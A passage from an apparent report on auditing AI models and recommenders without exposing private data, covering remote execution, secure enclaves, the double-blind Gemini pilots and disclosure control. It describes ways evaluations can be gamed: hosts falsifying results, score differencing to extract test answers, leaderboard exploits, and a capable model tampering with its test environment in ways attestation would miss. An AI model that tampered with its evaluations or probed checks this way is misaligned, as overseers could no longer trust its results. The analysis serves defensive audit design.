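The program keeps the posts that the recommender ranked first and counts them by topic. She submits it with a description of her project. Someone at the company reads the code, tries it on the mock data, and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. If the company approves, it runs the program on the real log, looks at the result and releases it. In the tutorial, each approval covers one program and one dataset, so she can't use it to ask something else. She might get back a table like this one, with invented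 numbers:

| Topic | Top-ranked posts |
|---|---|
| Careers | 410,000 |
| Business news | 240,000 |
| Technology | 149,999 |
| Living with a rare illness | 1 |

### Why the reviewer must also see the result

Anyone who reads this program can see that it returns counts, not names. But they can't tell from the code that one of the counts will be 1, because that depends on the records. The 1 reveals little on its own, but if the evaluator had also split the counts by town and occupation, people who know the only midwife in a small town might learn that her feed led with a post about a rare illness.

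The evaluator could add a line of code that hides small counts, and the reviewer could check that the line is there. That would not prevent two harmless requests from revealing private facts when combined, such as one table for all users and another for everyone except midwives in that town. Programs can also leak facts by accident, since an error message may include the value that caused the error.

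Even trained researchers often make mistakes in disclosure control. OpenSAFELY requires its users to take a course in it, to remove counts of seven or fewer, and to round the rest. According to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, unrounded counts still cause about 30% of rejections, and improperly removed small counts cause about 20%. Sometimes the researcher describes the right method but the code implements it incorrectly. A common mistake is to round a count but calculate the percentage from the original. If a table gives 13 out of 200 patients as "15" and "6.5%", a reader can recover the original count by taking 6.5% of 200.

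### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY uses remote execution for GP records in England. After NHS England approves the project, the researcher writes code on her own computer, using randomly generated mock data, and submits it. OpenSAFELY runs the code automatically in the data centres of TPP and Optum, which supply GPs' record systems. The process OpenSAFELY describes has automated checks that the code will run, but no step at which a person approves it. Instead, OpenSAFELY relies on limits on what the code can extract, a public log and checks on the results.

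OpenSAFELY's limits come from its query language, which allows only one row per patient. The Bennett Institute, the Oxford team that builds the platform, gives an example in *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026): two patients have five statin prescriptions between them. A researcher can't extract the prescriptions as five separate rows, but she can extract two rows, each with a patient's first and last prescription dates and the number of prescriptions. She therefore has to decide in advance what she needs, which keeps unnecessary detail out of her dataset. But this would be awkward for auditing a model that reads a patient's whole history in order, and OpenSAFELY rules out neural networks anyway. The platform is better suited to checking a simple risk score against what later happened to patients.

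A public website shows who ran code on the records and when. The code becomes public when the researcher shares her results, or within 12 months of being run if she never finishes. In an audit, this would let the model owner check exactly how the evaluator counted errors. It would also prevent the evaluator from secretly trying 20 versions of an analysis and reporting only the most damning.

When a job finishes, the researcher can view summary tables inside the secure environment, but not the records. To take a table out, she has to explain what it shows, and two trained checkers independently approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Until both approve, she may not describe the results to a colleague, according to OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs*.

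These checks usually take little work. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The checkers responded to 91% of them within a week, although a response could be a demand for changes. Of 75 reviews that checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour.

According to OpenSAFELY (2026), analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects by spring 2026. Until February 2026, it accepted only research related to COVID-19. In January, OpenSAFELY told its oversight board that over 80% of GP practices had agreed to wider use (OpenSAFELY, 2026). NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* describes the wider service as a pilot that will end in March 2027 unless the government extends it. The Nuffield Department of Primary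 Care Health Sciences at Oxford lists a charge of £25,000 per project, which a small campaign group could hardly afford. Coverage can also change, as in January 2026, when researchers had no access to Optum's records pending a funding agreement between Optum and NHS England.

### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack online. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments against extremist content. Its members later backed a project to let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms. In the first phase, which ended in November 2023, four researchers got remote access through PySyft to data from LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

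LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, which makes software for differential privacy. LinkedIn required the researchers to use that software and set a privacy budget for each query. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of American jobs, while manual work was under-represented.

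Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but it may only show that office workers post more on LinkedIn than bricklayers do. To attribute the result to the recommender, the researchers would have needed to know which posts it ranked lower, and the log contained only top-ranked posts.

They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly recommendations were spread across items. It is 0 if every item is recommended equally often and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all the recommendations.

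| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The two LinkedIn figures are too close to show much difference between the rankings. Dailymotion's main algorithm clearly concentrated attention more than its second one did. The gap between the platforms is harder to interpret, because people use a professional network and a video site differently.

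Dailymotion supplied 10 million records, and its staff approved each query by hand. The company gives each video a "suggestiveness" score based on signs of violence and sexual content. Its main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. The researchers had to rely on the company's score, so this finding is reassuring only if the score is accurate.

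Accounts differ on whether Dailymotion's results also contained added noise. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* says Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, but a UK government case study, *OpenMined*, says differential privacy covered the queries on both platforms.

The reported findings do not cover terrorist content or how recommendations affected the people who saw them. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing of Social Media Algorithms* lists real-world effects as a topic for future work that would need data from other sources. It also names the four people who wrote the project's technical report, and *Private Map-Secure Reduce* lists all four as belonging to OpenMined. Much of the evidence that the method works therefore comes from the organisation that built it.

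### A language model's training data

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to test whether an outside evaluator could search training data she wasn't allowed to read. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a private set with many documents about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released only a summary.

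| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

An evaluator who received only the number of flagged documents could badly misjudge how many relevant documents there were. For every 100 documents the RSV search flagged, 11 were relevant. Those 11 were 60% of all the relevant documents, so there were about 18 in total, and the count of 100 was more than five times too high. For the subtilis search, false alarms and misses cancelled out, so the count would have been about right.

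EleutherAI could calculate these error rates because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, there may be no one who knows this. EleutherAI advises measuring a search's accuracy on other data before sending the search. The demonstration also used a dataset assembled for the purpose, so it doesn't show that a company would open a commercial model's training data.

### Users' conversations with chatbots

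Evaluators could learn from a chatbot's logs how people use it and how it responds to them. OpenMined calls such logs "gold-standard evidence" of a model's influence on the world, and Beers and Toner say the set-up used at Dailymotion could reveal whether a chatbot gives toxic answers. It is not clear that any AI company has given outside evaluators this kind of access to its users' conversations.

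Some work has come close. OpenMined's tutorial audits a small log from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Anthropic's Clio system has analysed over a million conversations with its Claude models, but it is an in-house tool. Anthropic took part in a PySyft trial with the AI Safety Institute, but the trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions rather than users' conversations.

Conversations would be harder to audit than LinkedIn's log. They don't come with a column marking bad medical advice, so the evaluator would have to send a classifier to label them. As with the RSV search, the resulting count could be several times too high, and she could not read the conversations to check. She would need to test the classifier first on conversations that people had agreed to share.

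### Working without seeing the records

Analysts normally explore data by looking at it, trying something and looking again. With remote execution, each attempt can require a new request. Good mock data reduces the number of attempts, and Wagh and colleagues say the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without it. But LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real log, which had many extreme values, so the researchers had to learn about the real data by sending one request after another.

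More realistic mock data would help, and Wagh and colleagues suggest that a data holder could include a few real records or an old snapshot of the data. With medical files, this would show the evaluator records she isn't supposed to see. It would be safer for her to use her first request to ask for basic facts about every column, such as its range and number of missing values. Data holders can also speed up approval by letting software accept any request that stays within a privacy budget. OpenSAFELY's automatic runs save time in a similar way.

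The Bennett Institute (2025) sees this restriction as an advantage, because researchers are less likely to bias their analysis if they can't keep adjusting it to the data. The same is true of an audit if the evaluator already knows what to ask, as the eye-screening evaluators did. Someone investigating an unexplained failure usually doesn't know this in advance.

Mistakes in the records are a more serious problem than delay. The counts in the invented table add up to 800,000. Suppose the log has a million top-ranked posts, 200,000 of them with no topic. The program leaves those out without warning, which is the default in pandas, the Python library it uses. Careers then appears to make up 51% of top-ranked posts, although only 41% are known to be about careers. If every row of the mock data had a topic, the test would not have revealed the problem.

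OpenSAFELY's team responded to this worry, according to RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), by saying that looking at raw values can give false reassurance and that researchers should rely on checks they specify in advance, such as having two people write the same analysis independently. Such checks would have caught the missing topics if the evaluator had also asked for the total number of posts. But they catch only errors that someone has anticipated. In the brain tumour challenge, an organiser looked at the scans and found empty outlines and blood marked as tumour. An evaluator who can't see the records could ask the data holder's staff to examine a random sample and answer set questions about it. EleutherAI suggests releasing a few records to the evaluator if the data holder can accept that.

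### Refusals and altered records

A host that reads the evaluator's code before approving it learns exactly what the evaluator is looking for, and it can turn down awkward requests. Beers and Toner note that companies using OpenMined's system have had the right to reject any question. They want legislation to require companies to cooperate with important research, and cite a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already works similarly for the largest platforms.

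Where no such law applies, the evaluator can negotiate the questions before the audit begins and insist on the right to publish every refusal and the reason given for it. Registries also have rules about what they release. For example, OpenSAFELY can reject results for individual GP practices, so an evaluator might be able to report that a risk score fails in some practices but not name them.

A dishonest host could also approve every question and falsify the answers. In OpenMined's tutorial, the model owner runs the code and deposits a result for the evaluator to download. It could deposit a different number, or run the code on a copy of the log without the embarrassing entries. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest set-up depends on the host's honesty, and EleutherAI left the problem for future work. A company or agency whose own model is under test has a motive to cheat, whereas registries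 seldom do because they rarely care how a study turns out. The evaluator still has no proof that the answers are true, even if the project showed, as the UK government case study says, that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

OpenMined proposes more elaborate set-ups that would make cheating very difficult. A secure enclave, for instance, can prove which code ran, but not that the log was complete when the company loaded it. A company could register a hash of its log each day, which would reveal later changes but not entries removed before the hash was made.

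An evaluator can test for missing entries by having volunteers use the product normally and save what it shows them. After the company has registered the hash, she names the volunteers and asks for the log's record of what they saw. If the company had deleted 5% of sessions at random, the chance that 100 saved sessions would all still be in the log is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A company that deleted only the worst sessions would be harder to catch, because the volunteers might never have had one.

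## Testing a secret model on secret data

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a commercial language model on a hospital's clinic notes, but the company won't install a copy at the hospital and the hospital won't send the notes to the company. Remote execution doesn't help, because the hospital has no copy of the model for the evaluator's code to test. The model and the notes have to be in the same computer's memory, and whoever operates that computer could normally read both.

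Encryption alone can't yet solve this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but Anthropic judges it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need, in a paper on running models confidentially. A secure enclave is the practical substitute. The processor decrypts the data to work on it, but in an area that the machine's operator can't read.

### How an enclave protects memory

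A dishonest cloud company could copy anything in its computers' memory. It could also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave guards against both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data, because no software can read the key out of the chip.

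None of this helps if the program inside the enclave leaks. If the program accepts remote logins, an administrator can log in and change it. If it contains an instruction to copy the data elsewhere, encrypted memory won't stop it. Developers of enclave software therefore disable remote login, keyboards and screens, and restrict the messages that programs can send out. The hospital and the company then need proof that the machine is running this software and nothing else.

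### Checking the software before sending anything

Attestation supplies the proof, and it depends on measurement, reproducible builds and verification.

As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, measures the next layer by calculating its hash before handing over control. The chip signs a report that lists these hashes, so neither the cloud company nor the customer who rented the machine can forge it. The report also includes a new public key, which the parties use to encrypt whatever they send. Without that key, a dishonest operator could show them a valid report from one machine and direct their data to another.

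A hash on its own shows that some fixed piece of software is running, but not what the software does. With a reproducible build, the developers publish the source code and ensure that building it always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the software, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the report. A hospital without the skills to do this can rely on other people's builds, because a single honest builder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose substituted software.

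As a last check before sending its data, a party verifies the enclave's report. It checks the chip's signature and compares every hash with the expected value. It also sends the enclave a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If any check fails, the party does not send its data.

Google's *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* works through an example with health data in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for running programs in enclaves. UWear, a fictional maker of wearable devices, wants another company's program to calculate how well UWear's users sleep. UWear reviews the program's code, notes its hash and writes the check that the program must pass before receiving any records. A hospital could do the same with an AI model, but the model's owner would rarely let the hospital read all the code.

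Trask and colleagues propose a solution. Secret code for running a model consists largely of calls to public functions that, for example, add or multiply tables of numbers. The owner can black out the sensitive parts, provided the enclave guarantees that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send anything over a network. The hospital doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates, but it can be confident that the code won't send the notes to the owner. An evaluator can hide parts of her scoring method in the same way.

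### Whom the parties still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of organisations that could cheat, but not to zero. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break its guarantees. The manufacturer writes the lowest layers of software, which are closed, so nobody else can rebuild them. That adds little risk, because users already depend on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip's signature. These layers are the same for every customer, which makes them hard to use against a particular hospital.

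According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, users also trust the suppliers of the enclave software to implement the protection correctly and fix flaws. Researchers have defeated some hardware of this kind by tampering with the machine itself, so it also matters who has physical access to the server.

### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues call their procedure a double-blind evaluation. It uses PySyft, the OpenMined software behind the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits, and has seven steps:

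1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers her test material and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit closely together, each party uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if the model takes queries in a standard format.
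5. Each uploads its real model or test material, along with its code. Either can black out parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code, including the proof that any blacked-out parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted it.

The real model and test material are already inside the enclave during the review, so the parties rely on PySyft not to run anything until both have approved.

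Whoever rents the enclave gets one special power, which is to switch it off. In an adversarial audit, a model owner that rented the enclave and expected a bad result could stop the test and blame a technical fault. The evaluator can avoid this by renting the enclave herself or by insisting on the right to report every interrupted run.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used no secret model or data. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of public biology data stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to offer this kind of protection.

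Writing, approving and running the five-question test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial also left the model's architecture fully visible to the evaluator, which a company with a proprietary model would be unlikely to accept.

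The 2026 pilots used real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model this way. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, so Google risked less than it would have with its most capable one.

In one pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the organisation behind MedPerf. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its staff judge them. In the other pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content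 that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts the evaluators used or how the model scored. The pilots are therefore evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with secrets they care about, but outsiders can't learn anything from them about how safe Gemini is.

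The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts the main memory. Trask and colleagues say the protection reduces computing performance by less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 post on the technical blog of NVIDIA, which sells the GPU, and did not measure it in the pilot. The slowdown depends on the task and is probably greater for one that keeps moving large files, such as medical scans, in and out of the GPU.

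Even a 20% slowdown would hardly matter for most audits, though. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, ahead of the extra computing. They hope standard checks will eventually reduce this work to something like looking for the padlock icon that shows a website's connection is secure.

Larger models pose a harder technical problem. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for an uncompressed model with 70 billion parameters. The biggest models would need many GPUs with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model, so a cluster would need safeguards that a single GPU doesn't.

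### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of the full procedure in several ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

| Protection in the full design | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can inspect the model owner's code, or confirm that hidden parts use only approved functions | Some of Google's code relied on proprietary functions that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict |
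| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash | Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because they require Google's private signing keys |
| Each party checks the attestation for itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report |

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Rewriting the software to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering for this project.

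These gaps matter more together than separately, because Google had several roles. An enclave normally protects a customer from a cloud company that has little reason to attack. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model owner from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. It supplied the building, the operating system, some unreadable code and the service that confirmed the setup was correct. The prompts are very unlikely to have leaked by accident, and preventing accidental leaks was one of the pilot's main aims. But the pilot is weaker evidence that prompts would be safe from a model owner determined to cheat.

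Some of this is easy to improve. Google Cloud accepts that customers in regulated industries such as healthcare may require attestation by a third party. By July 2026 it had made Intel's verification service generally available in Confidential Space, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). The AI company Cohere already uses the same service for one of its products, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. An evaluator could also rent the enclave from a competitor of the model owner. But a different verifier would not let anyone rebuild Google's operating system or read the hidden code, so those gaps need separate work.

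### Test prompts and patients' records

The Gemini pilots protected test prompts, not personal records. If a prompt leaks, the evaluator has to write another, but a patient can't replace a leaked psychiatric history. AVERI could accept the uninspected code because the main risk was to the benchmark. A hospital that accepted it would be risking the privacy of patients who had no say in the decision.

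The pilot's results also left the enclave in a form that would often be unacceptable for medical data. AVERI's staff read the model's responses to judge them, and if the model had been summarising clinic notes, each response would have described a patient. The evaluator would need permission to see such summaries, or the scoring would have to happen inside the enclave so that only totals came out. A program can easily score a diagnosis inside the enclave by comparing it with the record. Judging a summary usually takes a person or another AI model, and a second model would be more software for the hospital to approve.

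The hospital would still need a legal basis for the test, since putting records into an enclave counts as using them even if nobody reads them. If the enclave is in a commercial cloud, the records also leave the hospital, which some data holders' rules forbid even when the records are encrypted.

### Brain scans in MedPerf

A change to MedPerf has brought medical audits in enclaves closer. Its original design leaves a copy of the model at every hospital, which adds to the risk of theft. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that since August MedPerf can also run in Confidential Space, with the same type of GPU and the same Intel memory protection as the Gemini pilot. The model runs on the patients' data inside the enclave, where neither the participants nor Google can view the data or the model's code.

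In an earlier proof of concept, MLCommons had data owners deposit a dataset in an enclave together with a digital contract that enforced rules on its use. The enclave could be in the cloud or on the data owner's premises. The on-premises option would suit a hospital whose records are not allowed to leave the building.

It is less clear how much the new version has been used. Trask and colleagues, who include people from MLCommons and Google, say MedPerf has evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space. Mitchell reports that researchers already use the technology in the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative. Neither account gives the number of hospitals, scans or models in the enclave runs.

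Other details in the announcement are easy to mistake for results from the enclave. Mitchell mentions a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. That gap is a good argument for testing at many sites, but Mitchell does not say that the test took place in an enclave. The initiative was also international before the new version launched, and MLCommons reported that 51 institutions had joined its second study by August 2024, two years earlier. Yury Velichko, a radiology researcher at Northwestern University, praises Google Cloud in the announcement for "federated learning", which means training a model across several sites rather than testing a finished one.

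Medical imaging models have been shown to run in this kind of enclave. The claim that hospitals can routinely use it to test secret models on their patients' scans has been announced but not yet demonstrated. MLCommons could strengthen the claim with little effort by running a public model on public scans both inside and outside the enclave and publishing the scores, the running times and the hours that staff spent on approvals.

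### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation shows which software ran, but as with remote execution, someone still has to check the results for facts about individuals before they are released. Hidden code makes this check harder because a dishonest model owner could write code that disguises parts of the notes as ordinary predictions. The approved functions would stop that code from contacting the owner directly, but it could still put the information in the results. The owner should therefore not receive detailed results until someone independent has checked them, and preferably should receive only totals.

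Attestation also does not show that the tested model is the one customers use. If customers can reach the model only through the company's servers, the evaluator has no copy of the deployed model to hash and compare with the tested one. She could send the same harmless queries to both and look for differences, but matching answers would not prove that the models are identical.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help to test highly capable models that might tamper with their own test environment. They suggest that if a model changed its software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the measurements they describe take place when software loads. A later change in memory would not alter the hash that the chip had already signed, so the evaluator would need another way to detect it.

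Attestation covers the software but not the data, so it would not reveal missing log entries or honest mistakes in the records. In the brain tumour challenge, for example, an enclave would have treated the faulty expert outlines as correct.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes using the same kind of hardware to certify properties of confidential datasets and models, so that third parties can verify those properties. A hospital might prove, for example, that its dataset contains at least 300 patients recorded as having a certain disease, without showing anyone the records. A program can count those entries but can't determine whether the diagnoses are correct, so someone with permission to open the records still has to check a sample.

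## Checking what leaves

Whether an audit runs in a TRE, by remote execution or in an enclave, its results have to leave. Most results are counts and percentages, which registries have long experience of checking. They know much less about checking the individual examples of failure that often convince people a model has a problem.

### Minimum counts

The most basic rule is a minimum cell count, under which the data holder won't release a table if any cell describes fewer than a set number of people. Three is the lowest sensible minimum. A cell with one person reveals that person's data, and in a cell with two, each person can subtract her own data to learn the other's. In a cell with three, two people would have to combine their data to learn the third's.

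Most TREs set a higher minimum to leave some margin. The University of Dundee's TRE expects at least 5 people in a cell, according to HIC's *Introduction* to its disclosure checks. The Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland requires 10 (HBS, 2026). The smallest count OpenSAFELY releases is 8, which it rounds to 10. It stopped releasing counts of 6 and 7 because, after rounding to the nearest 5, a published "5" could only mean one of those two numbers, according to its *Updated disclosure control guidance*.

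These minimums have little scientific basis. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) reports minimums from 3 to 30 among secure facilities in the UK public sector alone. The Office for National Statistics chose 10 for its research laboratory in 2003 partly because one researcher there already used it, and many others followed. Ritchie tried 16 minimums on simulated and real data and found no point at which the risk clearly dropped.

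A higher minimum cell count can expose more of the cells it is meant to hide. Suppose one table shows 40 people aged 60 to 64, and another shows 36 people of that age without a degree but hides the number with one. The second table's total leaves out the hidden cell, but a reader can still subtract 36 from 40 to recover the missing 4. A higher minimum hides more cells, so there are more that a reader might recover this way.

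### Error rates and other audit results

If an evaluator reports that a model detected 95% of 20 cases, she also reveals that it missed one. Ritchie found that raising the minimum did little to prevent this kind of leak. In simulations with 5,000 records, a minimum of 15 exposed almost as many counts of one or two as a minimum of 3. A checker therefore needs to see how many cases the model detected and how many it missed, and both numbers must meet the minimum.

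A minimum count makes good models harder to report on than bad ones. If the minimum is 10, an evaluator needs about 100 cases to publish a miss rate of 10%, but about 500 to publish one of 2%. The eye-screening team planned for about 300 cases in Black patients. A system that missed 10% of them would have 30 misses, a count that all three TREs would release. A system that missed 2% would have six, which only Dundee would release. The evaluator could still report that the system missed fewer than 10 of the 300 and therefore detected at least 97%. She should not add an exact confidence interval, because a reader could use it to work out the hidden count.

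Some other common audit results also describe individuals. The lowest score a model gave any cancer patient belongs to one patient, so TREs typically refuse to release minimums and maximums. A ROC curve, which shows how detections and false alarms change as the alarm threshold moves, can have a separate step for each patient if the evaluator draws it exactly. Plotting it at only a few thresholds avoids this. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* asks for the counts behind every plot, even if the plot seems too small to read.

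Tables of amounts carry another risk, because one or two people may account for most of a total. Suppose 12 people in a town sent a chatbot 10,000 messages about debt, and two of them sent 9,500. The table meets a minimum of 10 people, but either of those two could closely estimate how many messages the other sent. Dominance rules guard against this. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that, by default, requires the two largest contributors to make up less than 90% of the total.

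TRE staff said dominance was mostly a problem in business data, according to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023). It could matter more in audits of chatbot logs if a few people use the product far more than everyone else.

### Fixed rules or judgement

A TRE can treat its minimum as a fixed rule or as a starting point. The Bennett Institute's *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) points out that fixed rules are clear, consistent and easy to apply without special training, but they can block harmless results. Under the alternative, called principles-based checking, a researcher can ask for an exception but must show that the result is important, that it discloses nothing about an individual and that the request is exceptional. The checker makes the final decision. *Quantitative Data*, a guide to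 output checking, reports that all the UK's major secure environments for social science and public health work this way, except in Northern Ireland.

Suppose a model missed 4 of the 9 cases in a small ethnic group. Under a fixed minimum of 10, the evaluator couldn't publish this result. Under principles-based checking, she could argue that nobody could identify the nine patients, because they came from a region of five million people and the table gives no ages, dates or towns. The result's importance is more debatable, because with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%, but it might be the only warning that the model fails these patients.

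Statistics Denmark's *Output checking* lists two types of error: releasing a result that discloses confidential information, and withholding a safe one. The second can do more harm in an audit, where it might leave a dangerous fault unreported, than in ordinary research, where it may only weaken a paper.

Many TREs have two people check each result. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the second person look only at results the first has passed. This saves time, although the second checker may trust the first too much. OpenSAFELY's checkers work independently and have to pass an exam before they start, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

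### A difference of one patient

A checker can approve two tables that are each safe alone but together reveal a patient's result. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model missed the disease in 61 of 1,204 patients. The vendor objects that it never designed the model for people over 90, so she publishes a second table that leaves out the only patient over 90. Comparing the two tables reveals whether the model missed the disease in that patient.

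| Table | Patients | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,204 | 61 |
| Without the patient over 90 | 1,203 | 60 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the two tables, which is called differencing, shows that the patient over 90 had the disease and that the model missed it. Anyone who knows she was in the audit can now work out her diagnosis, even though every count in both tables is far above any TRE's minimum.

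Rounding to the nearest 5 works here because both tables would show 1,205 patients and 60 missed cases. But if the model had missed 63 cases with her and 62 without her, the tables would show 65 and 60, and a reader who knew that the tables differed by one patient could tell that she was a missed case. Rounding to the nearest 5 fails this way for one in every five possible counts.

Data holders can't rule out differencing completely. As Ritchie points out, proving that nobody could difference a table would require knowing every other table from the same data, including future ones. Statistical agencies reduce the risk by planning their tables together. An evaluator can do the same by submitting all her breakdowns at once and deciding who is in the audit before she sees any results. If the vendor's objection is sound, she should replace the first table before publication instead of adding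 a second.

### Scores that give away the answers

Subtracting one score from another can also reveal test answers. Suppose an evaluator tells a company exactly how many of 1,000 yes-or-no test cases its model got right. The company reverses the model's answer to one case and asks for another run. If the score rises by one, the new answer is correct, and if it falls by one, the old answer was. The company could learn all 1,000 answers by repeating this for each case.

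Rounding the score defeats this trick, but another still works. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant in a machine-learning competition could climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The contestant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On a test of 1,000 cases, random guesses typically score a point or two above or below 50%, so scores rounded to a whole percentage point are precise enough to identify the sets worth keeping. A thousand submissions would produce a combined score of roughly 70%.

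In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), Jacob Whitehill describes a different method, which he used in a competition on cervical cancer screening. The competition scored the probabilities that contestants gave for each image. Whitehill chose his so that each score revealed the answers for several images, and he reached a perfect score in the first stage without training a model.

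Blum and Hardt's remedy was to publish a new score only if it beat the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. An evaluator can usually be stricter by allowing one scored run per model version and limiting the number of versions.

In a medical audit, the correct answers are patients' diagnoses. A vendor could submit two versions of a model that differ only in their answers for people over 90. If the data included only one such patient, the difference between the two exact scores would reveal her diagnosis. Checkers should therefore treat repeated runs on the same patients as overlapping tables.

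An enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the leak is in the result. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) studied average salaries calculated without anyone seeing the individual figures. A single average that included at least five other people reduced an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary by less than 5%. A second average on an overlapping group revealed more, and when the person was in both groups, this additional disclosure was smallest if half the group had changed. An evaluator who retests a model every year on mostly the same patients protects them less than one who replaces half of them each time.

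### The mathematics of differential privacy

Minimum counts and rounding rely on a guess about what else a reader knows. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on such a guess. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra person. A procedure M, which turns a dataset into a published result, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

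P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

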